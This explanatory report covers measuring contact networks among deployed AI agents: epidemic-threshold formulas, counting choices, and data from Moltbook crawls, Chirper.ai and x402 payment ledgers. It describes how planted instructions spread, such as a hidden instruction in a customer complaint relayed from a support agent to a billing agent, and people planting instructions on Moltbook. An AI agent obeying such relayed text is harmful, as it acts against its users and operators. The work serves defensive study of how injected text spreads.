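# Measuring who is in contact with whom among deployed AI agents: data sources, sampling and inference

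## Agents, contacts and why the number of contacts per agent matters

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. The term has no settled definition, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, lists this first among the reasons why agents are hard to study. The study defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", and its examples of actions include sending messages to other agents. Each request that an agent makes to a tool is a tool call. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. One server might give access to a company's calendar and another to its customer database, and any number of agents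 can connect to the same server.

Agents also read what other agents wrote. One agent may message another directly, or the text may go through a shared resource, meaning a mailbox, document store, web page or tool server that several agents read or write. Suppose a support agent summarizes a customer's complaint in a ticket, and a billing agent later opens the ticket and issues a refund. If the support agent got the amount wrong, the billing agent refunds the wrong amount. If the customer hid an instruction in the complaint and the support agent copied it into the ticket, the billing agent reads the instruction too.

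A contact is an event in which text that one agent produced enters the input of another, directly or through a shared resource. The contact graph has a node for each agent and an arrow (an edge) for each contact, pointing from the source of the text to its reader. An agent's degree is the number of distinct agents it is in contact with. Because text flows one way, there are two kinds of degree. In-degree is the number of agents whose text an agent receives, and out-degree is the number of agents that receive its text. Ten messages from the same sender add only one to the reader's in-degree.

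Two populations of agents can have the same average degree but very different degree distributions, meaning the share of agents that have each degree. For anything that spreads from agent to agent, the most useful summary of this distribution, apart from the average, is the second moment, which is the average of the squared degree. Squaring gives much more weight to hubs, the few agents whose degree is far above the average. One agent with degree 100 adds as much to the sum of squares as 10,000 agents with degree 1.

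### The epidemic threshold

Work on computer viruses showed why squared degrees matter. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examined prevalence records for 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000 and found a pattern that the usual model could not explain. In that model every machine is either healthy or infected. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate at which an infected machine passes the virus along each of its links, divided by the rate at which it recovers. If all machines have about the same number of links, there is a sharp epidemic threshold in λ. Below it the virus dies out exponentially fast, and above it the virus spreads quickly and persists.

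The real viruses instead persisted at very low levels, with typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although anti-virus software usually appeared within days or weeks. To fit the model, every strain would have needed a spreading rate just above the threshold, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The two physicists largely resolved this puzzle by dropping the assumption that machines have similar numbers of links.

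For agents, λ is roughly the number of times that an affected agent passes a text on along one contact before somebody cleans it up or the text drops out of its memory. To see where the threshold comes from, follow one contact from an affected agent to whoever is at the other end. That agent is not a typical one. An agent with 100 contacts sits at the end of 100 of them, so a contact picked at random leads to an agent of degree k with a probability proportional to k times the share of agents that have that degree. Averaged in this way, the degree of the agent one arrives at is the second moment divided by the mean degree. Each newly affected agent then passes the text to λ times that many others, and the outbreak grows if the product is above 1. So the threshold is

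λc = mean degree / second moment = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where the angle brackets stand for averages over all agents. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) derives the formula more carefully and credits it to Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani. If every agent has the same degree, the second moment is just the mean squared and the threshold becomes 1 divided by the mean degree.

Recent work on agents uses this special case. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a set of experiments on ideas that language-model agents pass to one another, gives the rule of thumb that for an idea to take off, agents must interact with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection at each step. The projection in *AgentWorm* (2026) likewise assumes a homogeneous network in which each agent has the same average number of connections, five in its worked case. The assumption is reasonable for a first estimate,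 but the spread of the computer viruses did not fit it.

In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, a companion paper to the letter, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated epidemics on two kinds of network with the same average degree of 6. In the first, nearly all nodes had close to 6 links, and the infection took hold above a threshold spreading rate of about 0.164, compared with a predicted 1/6, or 0.167. The second had a heavy tail, meaning that very large degrees were much more common than a bell curve would allow. There they found no threshold in networks of up to 8.5 million nodes. A threshold of zero requires an infinite network, and in a real one the largest degree keeps the threshold above zero, though still far below the value for a network with equal degrees, according to both *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease* (2010) and *Epidemic dynamics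 in finite size scale-free networks*.

### A network of 10,000 agents

Suppose a network has 10,000 agents, of which 9,900 have 4 contacts each and 100 have 104 each. The example is crude, but readers can check everything about it by hand.

The degrees add up to 39,600 + 10,400 = 50,000, so the mean degree is 5. The squared degrees add up to 158,400 + 1,081,600 = 1,240,000, so the second moment is 124. The threshold is the mean degree divided by the second moment, 5/124, or about 0.040. The hubs are 1% of the agents and have about a fifth of the contacts, but they account for 87% of the second moment.

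If all 10,000 agents had degree 5, the total number of contacts would be the same, but the threshold would be 1/5 = 0.2, five times as high. An analyst who knows only the average would call a text with a spreading rate of 0.1 harmless, although that rate is well above the actual threshold of 0.04.

Missing the hubs altogether is worse. A survey of only the 9,900 ordinary agents finds that each has four contacts and gives a threshold of 0.25. If contacts with the hubs are also missing from the ordinary agents' records, those agents appear to have about 3.2 contacts on average, and the estimate rises to about 0.30. Both estimates are too high, which is falsely reassuring. A dataset can therefore cover 99% of the agents, record all their contacts correctly, and still give a threshold that is wrong by a factor of six.

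A text can persist above the threshold even if few agents carry it at any moment. The equations in the 2014 review can also be used to calculate the share of agents in the example network that carry the text once that share has settled. At a spreading rate of 0.05, a quarter above the threshold, about 1.3% of all agents and 22% of the hubs carry it. At 0.2, where the equal-degree model still predicts that the text dies out, the shares are about 23% and 88%. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani made a similar point about viruses, which can survive at almost any spreading rate in networks with big hubs but infect very few nodes when the rate is low.

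### When text flows only one way

The formula so far treats a contact as something that can carry the text in both directions. That suits two agents in conversation. It does not suit an agent that publishes a daily summary which 500 others read and which never reads anything from them. For one-way contacts the threshold is

λc = mean degree / average of (in-degree × out-degree)

where the mean degree can be either the mean in-degree or the mean out-degree, since every contact has one source and one reader and the two averages must agree. Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks*, obtained this threshold for two models, one in which a recovered node can catch the infection again and one in which it cannot.

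The formula multiplies in-degree by out-degree because an agent must receive a text before it can pass it on. An agent that writes to thousands and reads nobody can start an outbreak but never relays one, and an agent that reads thousands and writes to nobody can't spread what it receives. Only agents that do a lot of both lower the threshold. If every agent's in-degree equals its out-degree, the formula returns to the mean degree divided by the second moment. If the two are independent, Tanimoto shows, it becomes 1 divided by the mean degree, as it would be without hubs.

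Suppose that in the example network 100 agents have both an in-degree and an out-degree of 104, and all the others have 4 and 4. The threshold is 0.040, as before. If instead one set of 100 agents has an out-degree of 104 and an in-degree of 4, and another set of 100 has the reverse, the distributions of in-degree and out-degree stay the same. But the average product of an agent's in-degree and out-degree falls from 124 to 24, and the threshold rises to about 0.21. So an analyst who has a good count of readers from one source and a good count of writers from another cannot calculate the threshold without knowing which readers are also the writers.

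Direction also matters because the chance that an outbreak happens and the share of the network it reaches, which are equal in two-way networks, can differ when contacts run one way. According to the 2014 review, either can be larger, depending on the shape of the network.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas treat all agents with the same degree (or the same pair of in- and out-degrees) as interchangeable, and every contact as equally likely to carry the text. They also assume an uncorrelated network, in which an agent's degree is unrelated to the degrees of the agents it is in contact with. They fit best when contacts change much faster than the text spreads, because the number of contacts an agent has then matters much more than which agents they are with.

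For static contacts, at least in the model where a recovered agent is immune, one can instead assume that the graph looks locally like a tree, with few short loops. If spreading is measured by the probability that the text crosses a given contact before the sender recovers, the threshold is then the mean degree divided by the difference between the second moment of the degree and its mean. In the example network that gives 5/119, about 0.042. The correction is small when hubs dominate, as they do here, and larger when they do not. If every agent has degree 5, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

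Deployed agents probably do not meet these conditions very well. If a company hands work from one agent to the next in a set order, the agents' contacts are fixed. In a team of five agents that all read the same notes, every contact is part of a short loop. The review collects results on how such departures affect the model with immunity. Short loops tend to raise the threshold and shrink outbreaks. The threshold is lower when hubs tend to be connected to other hubs, and higher when they are mostly connected to agents with few contacts. The last pattern may be common where a single popular agent serves many agents with few contacts, but this is a guess that measurement should test.

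Somebody who has the entire contact graph can avoid part of this. In the model without immunity, an approximation that keeps every edge gives a threshold of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix (the table of who is in contact with whom). But hardly anyone outside a laboratory experiment will have every edge, and one can hope to estimate only the degrees. The ratio of moments is more useful for comparing two estimates of the same population, and for seeing which missing agents would change the answer, than for forecasting.

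### Three choices before counting

All of this assumes that the degrees are known. In practice, an agent's degree is undefined until someone decides what counts as an agent, what counts as a contact, and what period to cover. The problem appears even in a very small log.

Suppose agent A writes one document to a shared store, and agents B, C and D each read it. B then sends C a message. C and D are two sessions (separate runs, each with its own working memory) of one deployment, meaning an agent that one operator has set up in one particular way. One person owns A and B, and another owns the deployment. Only C follows the document's instructions, and no agent acts on B's message.

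| What counts as a contact | What counts as a node | Nodes | Edges | A's out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sent | Session | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Text read | Session | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Text read | Deployment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Text read | Human owner | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Text acted on | Session | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is a correct count of the same events, but depending on the counting rule, A either is the most connected of the four agents or has no readers.

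A node can be defined as an account, a running session, a deployment or a human owner, and the choice can create or remove hubs. Suppose each of the 100 hubs in the example network is a deployment with 26 sessions, and each session has four contacts. With deployments as nodes, the threshold is 0.040. With sessions as nodes, the same contacts form a network of 12,500 nodes, all with degree 4, and the threshold is 0.25.

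Whether to count several sessions as one node or several depends on whether text that reaches one session can get to the others. *Mind Viruses* reset each agent's conversation between sessions, so the agent relied on files to carry information over. It counted an agent as infected only if its files held both the idea and directives likely to make the agent spread it in its next session. With that design, it makes sense to treat the agent and its files as one node, since a session that leaves nothing in the files can't spread the idea after it ends. Two sessions that share no files, memory or tools are better treated as two nodes, even if they run the same model under the same name.

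The available data often determine what can be counted as an agent. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public API into sessions, so its researchers analysed individual tool calls there and could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. Even where sessions are visible, the choice of unit changes the number of nodes. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so counting each session as a node gives about 1.7 times as many nodes as counting each person.

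Sent messages are the easiest events to log as contacts between agents, but probably the worst to rely on, because they leave out everything that passes through shared resources and include messages that nobody opens. Counting reads fixes both problems. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) records an edge from one agent to another whenever the second reads a version of a file that the first wrote, and reports 1,299 such edges across its runs. It treats whether the second agent then takes up what it read as a separate question.

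Taking up a text is harder to observe. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a random codeword, unrelated to the task, in a group of five agents and counted an agent as reached once the codeword appeared in its own output. This signal is clear and harmless, but repeating a word and obeying an instruction can each happen without the other.

λ has to match the event counted as a contact. If contacts are reads, the threshold should be compared with how often a read leads the reader to pass the text on. If contacts are only texts acted on, the degrees already reflect much of that effect, so it should not be applied again.

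Shared resources complicate the count of contacts per agent. If 100 agents write to a store and 100 others read all of it, replacing the store with direct edges between writers and readers produces 10,000 edges. If each reader opens only one document, it produces 100. Alternatively, the store can stay in the graph as a second kind of node. The 2014 review gives thresholds for such two-sided networks and applies them to diseases that pass between hosts and carriers such as mosquitoes. These thresholds depend on the degrees on both sides, so a single store that a great many agents use can matter even if no agent is a hub.

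A stream of contacts is usually turned into a graph by drawing an edge between two agents if they were in contact at any time in a chosen window. A longer window therefore gives larger degrees. An agent that reads text from four new agents a day has an in-degree of 4 in a daily graph and 28 in a weekly one. A natural window length is the time a text can keep influencing an agent, perhaps one session if nothing carries over and much longer if the agent writes to permanent memory. The spreading rate then has to refer to the same period.

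Grouping contacts into a window also loses their order. If B messages C at nine and reads A's document at ten, nothing in the document can have reached C through B, but the graph for that day still has arrows from A to B and from B to C. The review warns that such static graphs are often inappropriate when contacts change about as fast as the thing that spreads. Agents that exchange messages every minute seem to be such a case.

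### The ideal record

Since researchers will disagree about these choices, the best data would leave them open. That takes one line for each time an agent reads another's text, with six fields:

- the time of the read, and for stored text the time of writing as well, so that one can try several windows and keep the order of events;
- the source, identified by session, deployment and owner, because one can always merge sessions later and can never split a deployment that the log has already merged;
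- the reader, identified in the same way, so that each agent's in-degree and out-degree stay together;
- the channel, such as a direct message, a file or a tool's output;
- the resource, if there was one, down to the document or page, since "used the same store" is much weaker evidence of contact than "opened the same file";
- whether the reader acted on the text, which is the only field that bears on λ and the one that a log is least likely to contain.

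In the toy log this makes four lines, three for reads of A's document and one for a read of B's message, and every row of the table follows from them. Public agent platforms, where posts and replies are visible under account names, come closest to such a record. But a reply proves only that somebody read the post, and agents that read it without replying don't appear in the record.

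## Collecting contacts from public agent platforms and payment ledgers

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that every account is supposed to belong to an AI agent. Agents use an API (an interface for programs) to post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote. Humans are only supposed to watch. Posts and comments are public and carry account names, so anyone with a script can copy them, and at least eight research groups have. Most of them copied the site in its first month, but the populations they report range from a few hundred agents to about 185,000.

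### How a crawl works

To crawl a site, or copy it automatically, researchers first need access to its data. For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) opened an account that never posts and used its API key to download the site's first 3.5 days, up to the morning of 31 January. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that they could list posts and communities without logging in, and covered the twelve days to 8 February. For *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) paged through every post that the public endpoints returned on the morning of 2 February.

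Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, tried to collect 10,000 posts from the official API, but strict rate limits left them with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. The average degree and density they report imply a graph of only about 380 agents. They also mention that Meta has acquired the platform, so Meta now decides what outsiders may download. Price and colleagues had already warned that access could change and advised anyone repeating their study to check the rules first.

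Moltbook's API gave Holtz details only of agents that had posted or commented, so a crawler has to find accounts through their posts and comments. It lists posts and records their authors, then fetches the comments and records the commenters. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a pipeline that does this repeatedly, and ran 59 crawls over 30 days. The pipeline looks for new agents, communities and posts in the site's feeds, fetches the comment trees, adds profile information, and writes everything to a graph database. Each record keeps the platform's own identifier, so a comment crawled twice is counted only once.

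Most of the losses occur in the comments. Holtz could retrieve at most 1,000 comments per post, which affected only a few posts, while Price and colleagues could retrieve only 100. When they requested later pages of a busy discussion, the API often returned the same top comments again. It also returned only direct comments on posts, not the replies to those comments. Another 1,006 posts were listed as having comments but returned none, and 2,842 comments had no usable author name. A comment without an author cannot become an edge in the contact network, so a dataset released without author names cannot show who is in contact with whom.

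A crawl can miss much of a discussion. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the post with the most comments was about a security hole in the instruction files that agents download. They stored 2,489 comments on it but list its total as 126,454. That total probably comes from the site's own counter, since it exceeds the 101,500 comments in their entire dataset. If the counter is right, the crawl collected 2% of the comments. For their ten most active posts together, they stored 13,029 comments, while the listed totals add up to about 516,000.

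### Turning comments into contacts

Suppose agent A writes a post, B comments on it, and C replies to B's comment. Holtz, like Hou and Ji, draws one arrow from B to A and another from C to B. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post, so both arrows end at A. Price and colleagues have only the arrow from B to A, because the API did not return replies like C's. C probably read both A's post and B's comment, so none of these methods captures every contact.

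The edges in all of these graphs also point the wrong way for studying spread. They run from commenter to author because the researchers were interested in attention. Text moves from author to commenter, since B could respond to A's post only after the post had entered B's input. In a contact graph, the edge therefore runs from A to B, and the in-degree these papers report is the out-degree in the contact graph. Holtz found that the median agent had received replies from six others and had replied to one. These replies show that the median agent's text had reached six other agents and that the agent had read text from one.

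Forgetting to reverse the arrows does not change the threshold, because the formula for one-way contacts is symmetric in in-degree and out-degree. It does swap the probability of an outbreak with the share of the network an outbreak reaches, and it changes which agents look dangerous. When Sodano and colleagues removed the 1% of accounts that commented on the most others, the largest connected part of the network shrank to 75% of its original size, compared with 99% after random removals. They conclude that the network depends on the agents that actively generate interactions, but in the contact graph those accounts are the ones that read the most.

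Some commenters may not read the posts they comment on. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages are exact duplicates of others, and seven templates account for 16.1% of all messages. Among posts that get comments, the median time to the first one is 24 seconds. A script can paste the same advertisement under every new post without a language model reading any of them, so its comments are not evidence of contact. One account in the data of Sodano and colleagues wrote 120,969 comments, about 8% of the total. If many of the most prolific commenters are such scripts, the edges that keep the graph connected are also the least reliable. A simple test is to drop duplicate comments before drawing edges and see how much the degrees change.

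It is harder to tell whether text also flows back from commenter to author. An author's agent may well read the comments on its posts, but we can confirm this from the data only if it replies. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments have no replies and that about 20% of arrows are matched by one in the opposite direction. Price and colleagues found that 1% of arrows are matched. Much of the gap probably comes from their edge rule, since an author who answers a comment under its own post creates a return arrow in Holtz's graph but not in theirs. They also note that their limit of 100 comments may disproportionately remove reciprocal pairs.

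Price and colleagues also built a much looser graph, in which two agents share an edge if both have posted in the same community. It has 10,191 agents and about 32 million edges, so the average agent is linked to nearly 6,300 others, whereas the average agent in their comment graph has replied to fewer than eight. The difference comes mainly from one general community in which most agents post. Price and colleagues reduce its influence by giving larger communities less weight, but the edges still show only who might have read whom.

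Holtz found that accounts with many connections tend to interact with accounts that have few, and so did Price and colleagues. The correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge is −0.21 in Holtz's network and −0.09 in that of Price and colleagues. Hou and Ji found that the correlation is more negative than the degrees alone would produce. For agent platforms at least, this supports the guess that hubs mostly serve agents with few contacts, a pattern that raises the threshold somewhat above the value given by the simple formula.

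### What the crawls cover

| Crawl | Window in 2026 | Accounts | Posts | Comments | Comments per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 | 18.7 |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | 20,040 | 192,410 | 12.8 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 28 January–26 February | 11,874 | 57,465 | 101,500 | 8.5 |
| Sodano and colleagues | not stated | 39,924 | 235,572 | 1,540,238 | 38.6 |

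The crawl with the longest stated window has the fewest comments, fewer than Holtz collected in 3.5 days. If the crawls were equally thorough, a longer window should contain more comments, in total and per account. This crawl's coverage (the probability that the data include a given agent or contact) must therefore be far lower than his.

The same check works for single days. For 30 January, Holtz's dataset has about 57,600 comments, while Price and colleagues' has 3,040. The Price dataset is also missing posts. It has 20,040, of which 7,899 date from 2 February, leaving 12,141 for the other eleven days, but Holtz found 13,875 in the first 3.5 days alone. Some of the missing posts may have disappeared from the site between Holtz's crawl and Price's later one. The Price dataset also has no comments from 1 February, perhaps because of the 44-hour shutdown that *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026),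 a study of human influence on the site, describes.

Hou and Ji's data from the morning of 2 February contain 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed edges. Price and colleagues' comment graph from six days later is smaller, with 14,067 agents and 109,032 edges. The two studies define edges differently, but few comments have replies, so the definitions alone are unlikely to explain why the later graph has a third fewer edges.

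Two other crawls are much larger than any in the table. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents over one month in January and February. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Sodano and colleagues have about 8% as many comments as De Marzo and Garcia, and Mukherjee and colleagues about 0.5%. These percentages are rough because the crawls cover different periods, but the difference in dates could not plausibly explain gaps this large.

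The missing comments are also not a random sample. A limit of 100 comments per post leaves a post with twelve comments intact but removes nearly all the comments from a post with thousands, so the loss is concentrated in the hubs. For example, Price and colleagues found that the account eudaemon_0 had received comments from 423 distinct agents and had commented on 401. It therefore both reads and is widely read, a combination that lowers the threshold. But Mukherjee and colleagues found 895 distinct commenters on just one of its posts.

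One account out of 14,067 has a large effect on the estimate. With 423 readers, eudaemon_0 adds 423 × 401 = 169,623 to the sum of in-degree times out-degree, or about 12 per agent. With 895 readers, it adds about 26 per agent. If every account had the average in-degree and out-degree of 7.75, the average product would be 60. A crawl that truncates popular discussions therefore makes the network look safer than it is. The power-law exponents fitted to these crawls, which range from about 1.4 to 2.8, are distorted by the same truncation.

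As with any contact graph, the choice of time window matters. In the daily graphs of Price and colleagues, the average account replies to between two and six others, compared with 7.75 over the whole period. The median account was active for 2.5 minutes between its first and last visible action, and 46% of accounts acted only once. A twelve-day graph therefore connects many agents that were never active at the same time. This is appropriate for studying a post that stays on the site and continues to be read, but less suitable for a text that spreads only if each agent passes it on while running.

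### Agents that read and never post

Far more accounts are registered than appear in any crawl. De Marzo and Garcia report over 1.5 million registered agents, about 12% of which were active in their data, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million. The remaining accounts may include some that regularly read the site without ever posting and others that never ran after registration, which a comment crawl cannot distinguish.

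Leaving out silent readers does not change the estimated threshold for spread within Moltbook if they multiply every author's audience by the same factor. The number of contacts and the sum of in-degree times out-degree both grow by that factor, so the threshold stays the same. This is because an agent that never posts cannot pass a text on through the platform. It can still act on what it reads, though, and may repeat the text in an email or a shared file, which a crawl of the site will not find. Leaving out silent readers therefore mainly understates how many agents a text affects and hides the routes by which it could leave the platform.

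A more serious omission is the reading done by accounts that do post. If each of them reads ten authors for every one it comments on, its true in-degree and out-degree are both ten times the visible ones. The number of contacts then grows tenfold, but the average product of in-degree and out-degree grows a hundredfold, so the threshold per read is a tenth of the value calculated from the comment graph. Nobody outside the platform knows the actual ratio.

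Votes could help show which agents read a post, since an agent presumably reads a post before voting on it. But the API gave Price and colleagues only vote totals, not who cast them. Mukherjee and colleagues include upvotes as edges in their data model, but their 158,924 edges for posts, comments, replies and votes almost exactly equal the number of posts and comments combined, so few of them can be named votes.

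They also recorded what agents could have read. About twice a day, their crawler saved the list of posts on a feed page, making 31 snapshots that averaged 100 posts each. A post that never appears on a feed probably has few readers beyond its commenters. But a snapshot doesn't show which agents looked at the feed, and a post can appear and disappear during the ten or so hours between snapshots. An outside researcher can measure actual reads by linking to a web page in a post and counting how many agents fetch it, although this misses agents that read the post and ignore the link.

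### Accounts that are not independent agents

A crawl identifies accounts only by name, and on Moltbook an account name is weak evidence of an agent. In early February 2026, the site had little or no means of checking whether an agent or a human operated an account. Also in early February, the cloud security company Wiz found a security hole that exposed sensitive data from the site's backend, according to a Reuters report that Price and colleagues cite.

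Researchers disagree about whether humans take part in the site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats it as a society without human participants, while Hou and Ji describe a platform where agents and humans coexist. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) leaves the question open. The most active account in its data made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, which fits automation but does not prove that a language model wrote the posts.

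*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, explains that people configure agents there through text files that set out each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners leave their agents a lot of freedom, while others dictate nearly everything. The study also found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns and to plant instructions aimed at other agents.

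A person typing through an agent account is a problem for a contact graph because they behave differently from an agent. Agents still read the person's posts, so the account can start an outbreak. But the person probably won't obey an instruction in someone else's post, so the account won't relay an outbreak. Counting the account as an agent gives it both an in-degree and an out-degree, when only the out-degree is real.

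*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to use timing to separate scheduled agent posts, which come at regular intervals, from posts that people prompt at irregular times. The test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. A low value suggests scheduled operation and a high value suggests human prompting, as *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of automated behaviour in online markets, explains. The 44-hour shutdown provided a check. A human had to log each agent back in afterwards, so accounts with attentive owners should have come back first. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

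This is good evidence that irregular timing is related to human attention, but weaker evidence about who wrote any particular post. The study itself treats influence on timing and influence on content separately. An agent that posts whenever its owner gives it a task will look irregular even if it writes every word. The test also needs at least three posts to compare two gaps, so it gives no answer for most of the accounts that posted in the data of Price and colleagues, 67.6% of which posted only once.

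Counting owners instead of accounts does not solve the problem either. To claim an agent, its owner links it to an account on X, and Mukherjee and colleagues found 9,019 X accounts for their 11,874 agents. The handle of Moltbook's creator had 2,328 agents, and the next had four. They attribute this to the many agents he made for maintenance and testing. All ten of the agents whose posts drew the most discussion, including eudaemon_0, also carry his handle, so the owner field may hold a default value for some accounts.

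Merging accounts by owner would thus turn the ten most discussed agents and 2,318 others into one very large hub, while dropping them all as test accounts would lose most of the real hubs. Mukherjee and colleagues analyzed coordinated posts (posts on which at least five agents acted within ten minutes) both with and without known system-linked activity. Excluding that activity left 2,375 of the 5,479 posts. Until someone establishes what the handle means, analysts should also report degree estimates from this site both with and without its accounts.

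### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, an older site that resembles X, avoids part of this problem because the platform itself runs the agents. A user creates an agent with a short description of its personality, and the platform then repeatedly prompts it to choose its next action from a list. The agent remembers its past posts and actions. Each account is therefore one agent with one memory, and no owner types its posts. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, collected over 7 million English posts from 32,000 of these agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

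The listed actions include searching for posts, fetching recent trending posts and retrieving posts that mention the agent. Agents read posts through all of these actions, so a complete log of them would be close to an ideal record of contacts. Hashemi and Macy, however, describe a collection of posts and interactions and a graph of who follows whom. The graph includes the time of each follow. Moltbook's API provides nothing comparable, and Holtz could use it to find how many followers an agent had but not who they were.

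Like a reply, a follow points from reader to author, but it shows a channel that stays open, through which text may pass many times or not at all. Hashemi and Macy found that the posts of connected agents became about six times as similar over a year, also among agents that had started without a personality description. This suggests that text travels along follow edges. But agents that fetch the same trending posts could also grow alike without reading each other, so we cannot tell from this result how often a follow leads to a contact.

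The degree distribution of the follow graph has a heavy tail, but also an unusual bump at around 10 to 25 connections. The bump could come from how the platform suggests accounts or from habits the agents share, and neither necessarily applies to agents that companies deploy to do work. Restricting the data to English posts also excludes agents that write in other languages, though this probably matters less than the limits on Moltbook's comments.

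### Agent identities on blockchains

Anyone can read every transaction on a public blockchain, so the underlying data has no rate limits or missing pages. The ERC-8004 standard uses this openness to give agents a public identity. Its registries, on Ethereum and related blockchains, let someone register an agent, publish a description of its services and collect feedback from clients.

Each agent is registered from a blockchain address. Anyone can create any number of addresses for free, so the number of registering addresses may not match the number of owners. Registrations may not correspond to working agents either. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of payment and trust systems for agents, cites one study that found many registrations are placeholders and another that found richer evidence of use is concentrated in a small subset. The review argues that a useful identity would link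 the operator, the service's web address, the model version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and a record of past behaviour. Researchers could then count agents by deployment or by owner. Registration records alone provide nodes for a contact network but very few edges.

### Payments as contacts

The edges of a contact network might come from payments. x402, a protocol Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets a program pay for a single request to a website or API. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402, describes the parties to a payment. A shopper, which may be an agent, asks a merchant's server for a resource, and the server replies with a price. The shopper sends back a signed message authorizing the payment. The merchant passes the message to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the shopper's balance and then settles the payment on the blockchain.

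Because the facilitator submits the transaction, the blockchain lists the facilitator as its sender. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), a census of x402 payments, therefore identifies the payer as the address that signed the authorization, which the transfer record also lists as the source of the money, and the recipient as the address that receives it. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, the census found 136,708,672 settlements from 491,587 payers to 116,781 recipients, through 129 facilitator addresses. Treating the sender as the payer would produce a network with 129 false hubs, averaging over a million payments each.

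A second difficulty is to tell which transfers used x402 at all. The exchange between shopper and merchant happens on the ordinary web and leaves no trace on the blockchain. What remains is a transfer of USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, with a record that the payer authorized it by signature, and other applications produce exactly the same record. Three studies deal with this in different ways:

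- *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an analysis of the ERC-8004 system, counts every USDC transfer of this form and treats the result as an upper bound.
- *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* counts only those that went through a facilitator on a list that the community maintains, so it can miss facilitators that nobody has listed.
- *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for agent marketplaces, accepts a transfer if either the facilitator or the seller is known. It also accepts payments through two contracts that only x402 uses, and includes a second dollar token, USDT.

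Solana, another blockchain, does not have this signature record, so the census counts any USDC transfer for which a registered facilitator paid the transaction fee. This yields 49,477,928 settlements from 227,133 payers to 23,743 recipients.

The payment graph has an edge from each payer to each distinct recipient. As with replies, the edges point opposite to the flow of the most important text, because the shopper pays the merchant and the merchant's response enters the shopper's input. The shopper's request also carries text to the merchant, but usually less. Repeated payments to one merchant don't increase the degree, which makes a large difference here because the average payer on Base made 278 payments.

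Payment edges are weaker evidence of contact between agents than comments are. The merchant may be an ordinary weather or price service with no agent behind it, and the payer may be a script. Wallets also don't correspond one-to-one with agents, because many agents can share a wallet and one agent can use many. The ledger omits unpaid contacts, which are probably the large majority. However, it does provide the exact time of every payment and a complete list of the payments that match the chosen rule.

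### Manufactured settlements

People can fill even a complete ledger with payments to themselves. An operator with two wallets can pay from one to the other, send the money back, and repeat. The operator keeps the money, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* points out that the payer in an x402 transfer pays no blockchain fee. Settlements on Base totaled about $44 million, an average of 32 cents each, so even an operator who lost some money could afford thousands of them. An operator might do this to make a service look popular or to attract investors.

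*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how AI agents use blockchains, examined one x402 payment contract on Base and found money passing through chains of addresses that each forwarded nearly everything they received. One dollar sent through five such addresses produces several settlements and several edges. Addresses that forwarded at least 95% of their income accounted for at least $43,586, or 42% of the volume on the day studied, which leaves at most 58% as genuine activity. Even that overstates the genuine share, because the check misses a separate group of 763 payments of exactly $100.01, each from a different payer. Outside these patterns, the average settlement moved less than a cent.

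The share of dollars left after removing fake payments does not reliably indicate the share of edges left, and how much fake payments distort a degree distribution depends on the pattern of who pays whom. Suppose an operator adds 763 new wallets to the example network of 10,000 agents, and each pays the same recipient once. Under the formula for two-way contacts, the threshold falls from 0.040 to 0.028, because the recipient's squared degree alone is about 582,000. Under the formula for one-way contacts, it rises slightly, to 0.041, because the recipient receives payments but sends none. If the recipient then forwards the money to 763 further wallets, the one-way threshold also falls to 0.028.

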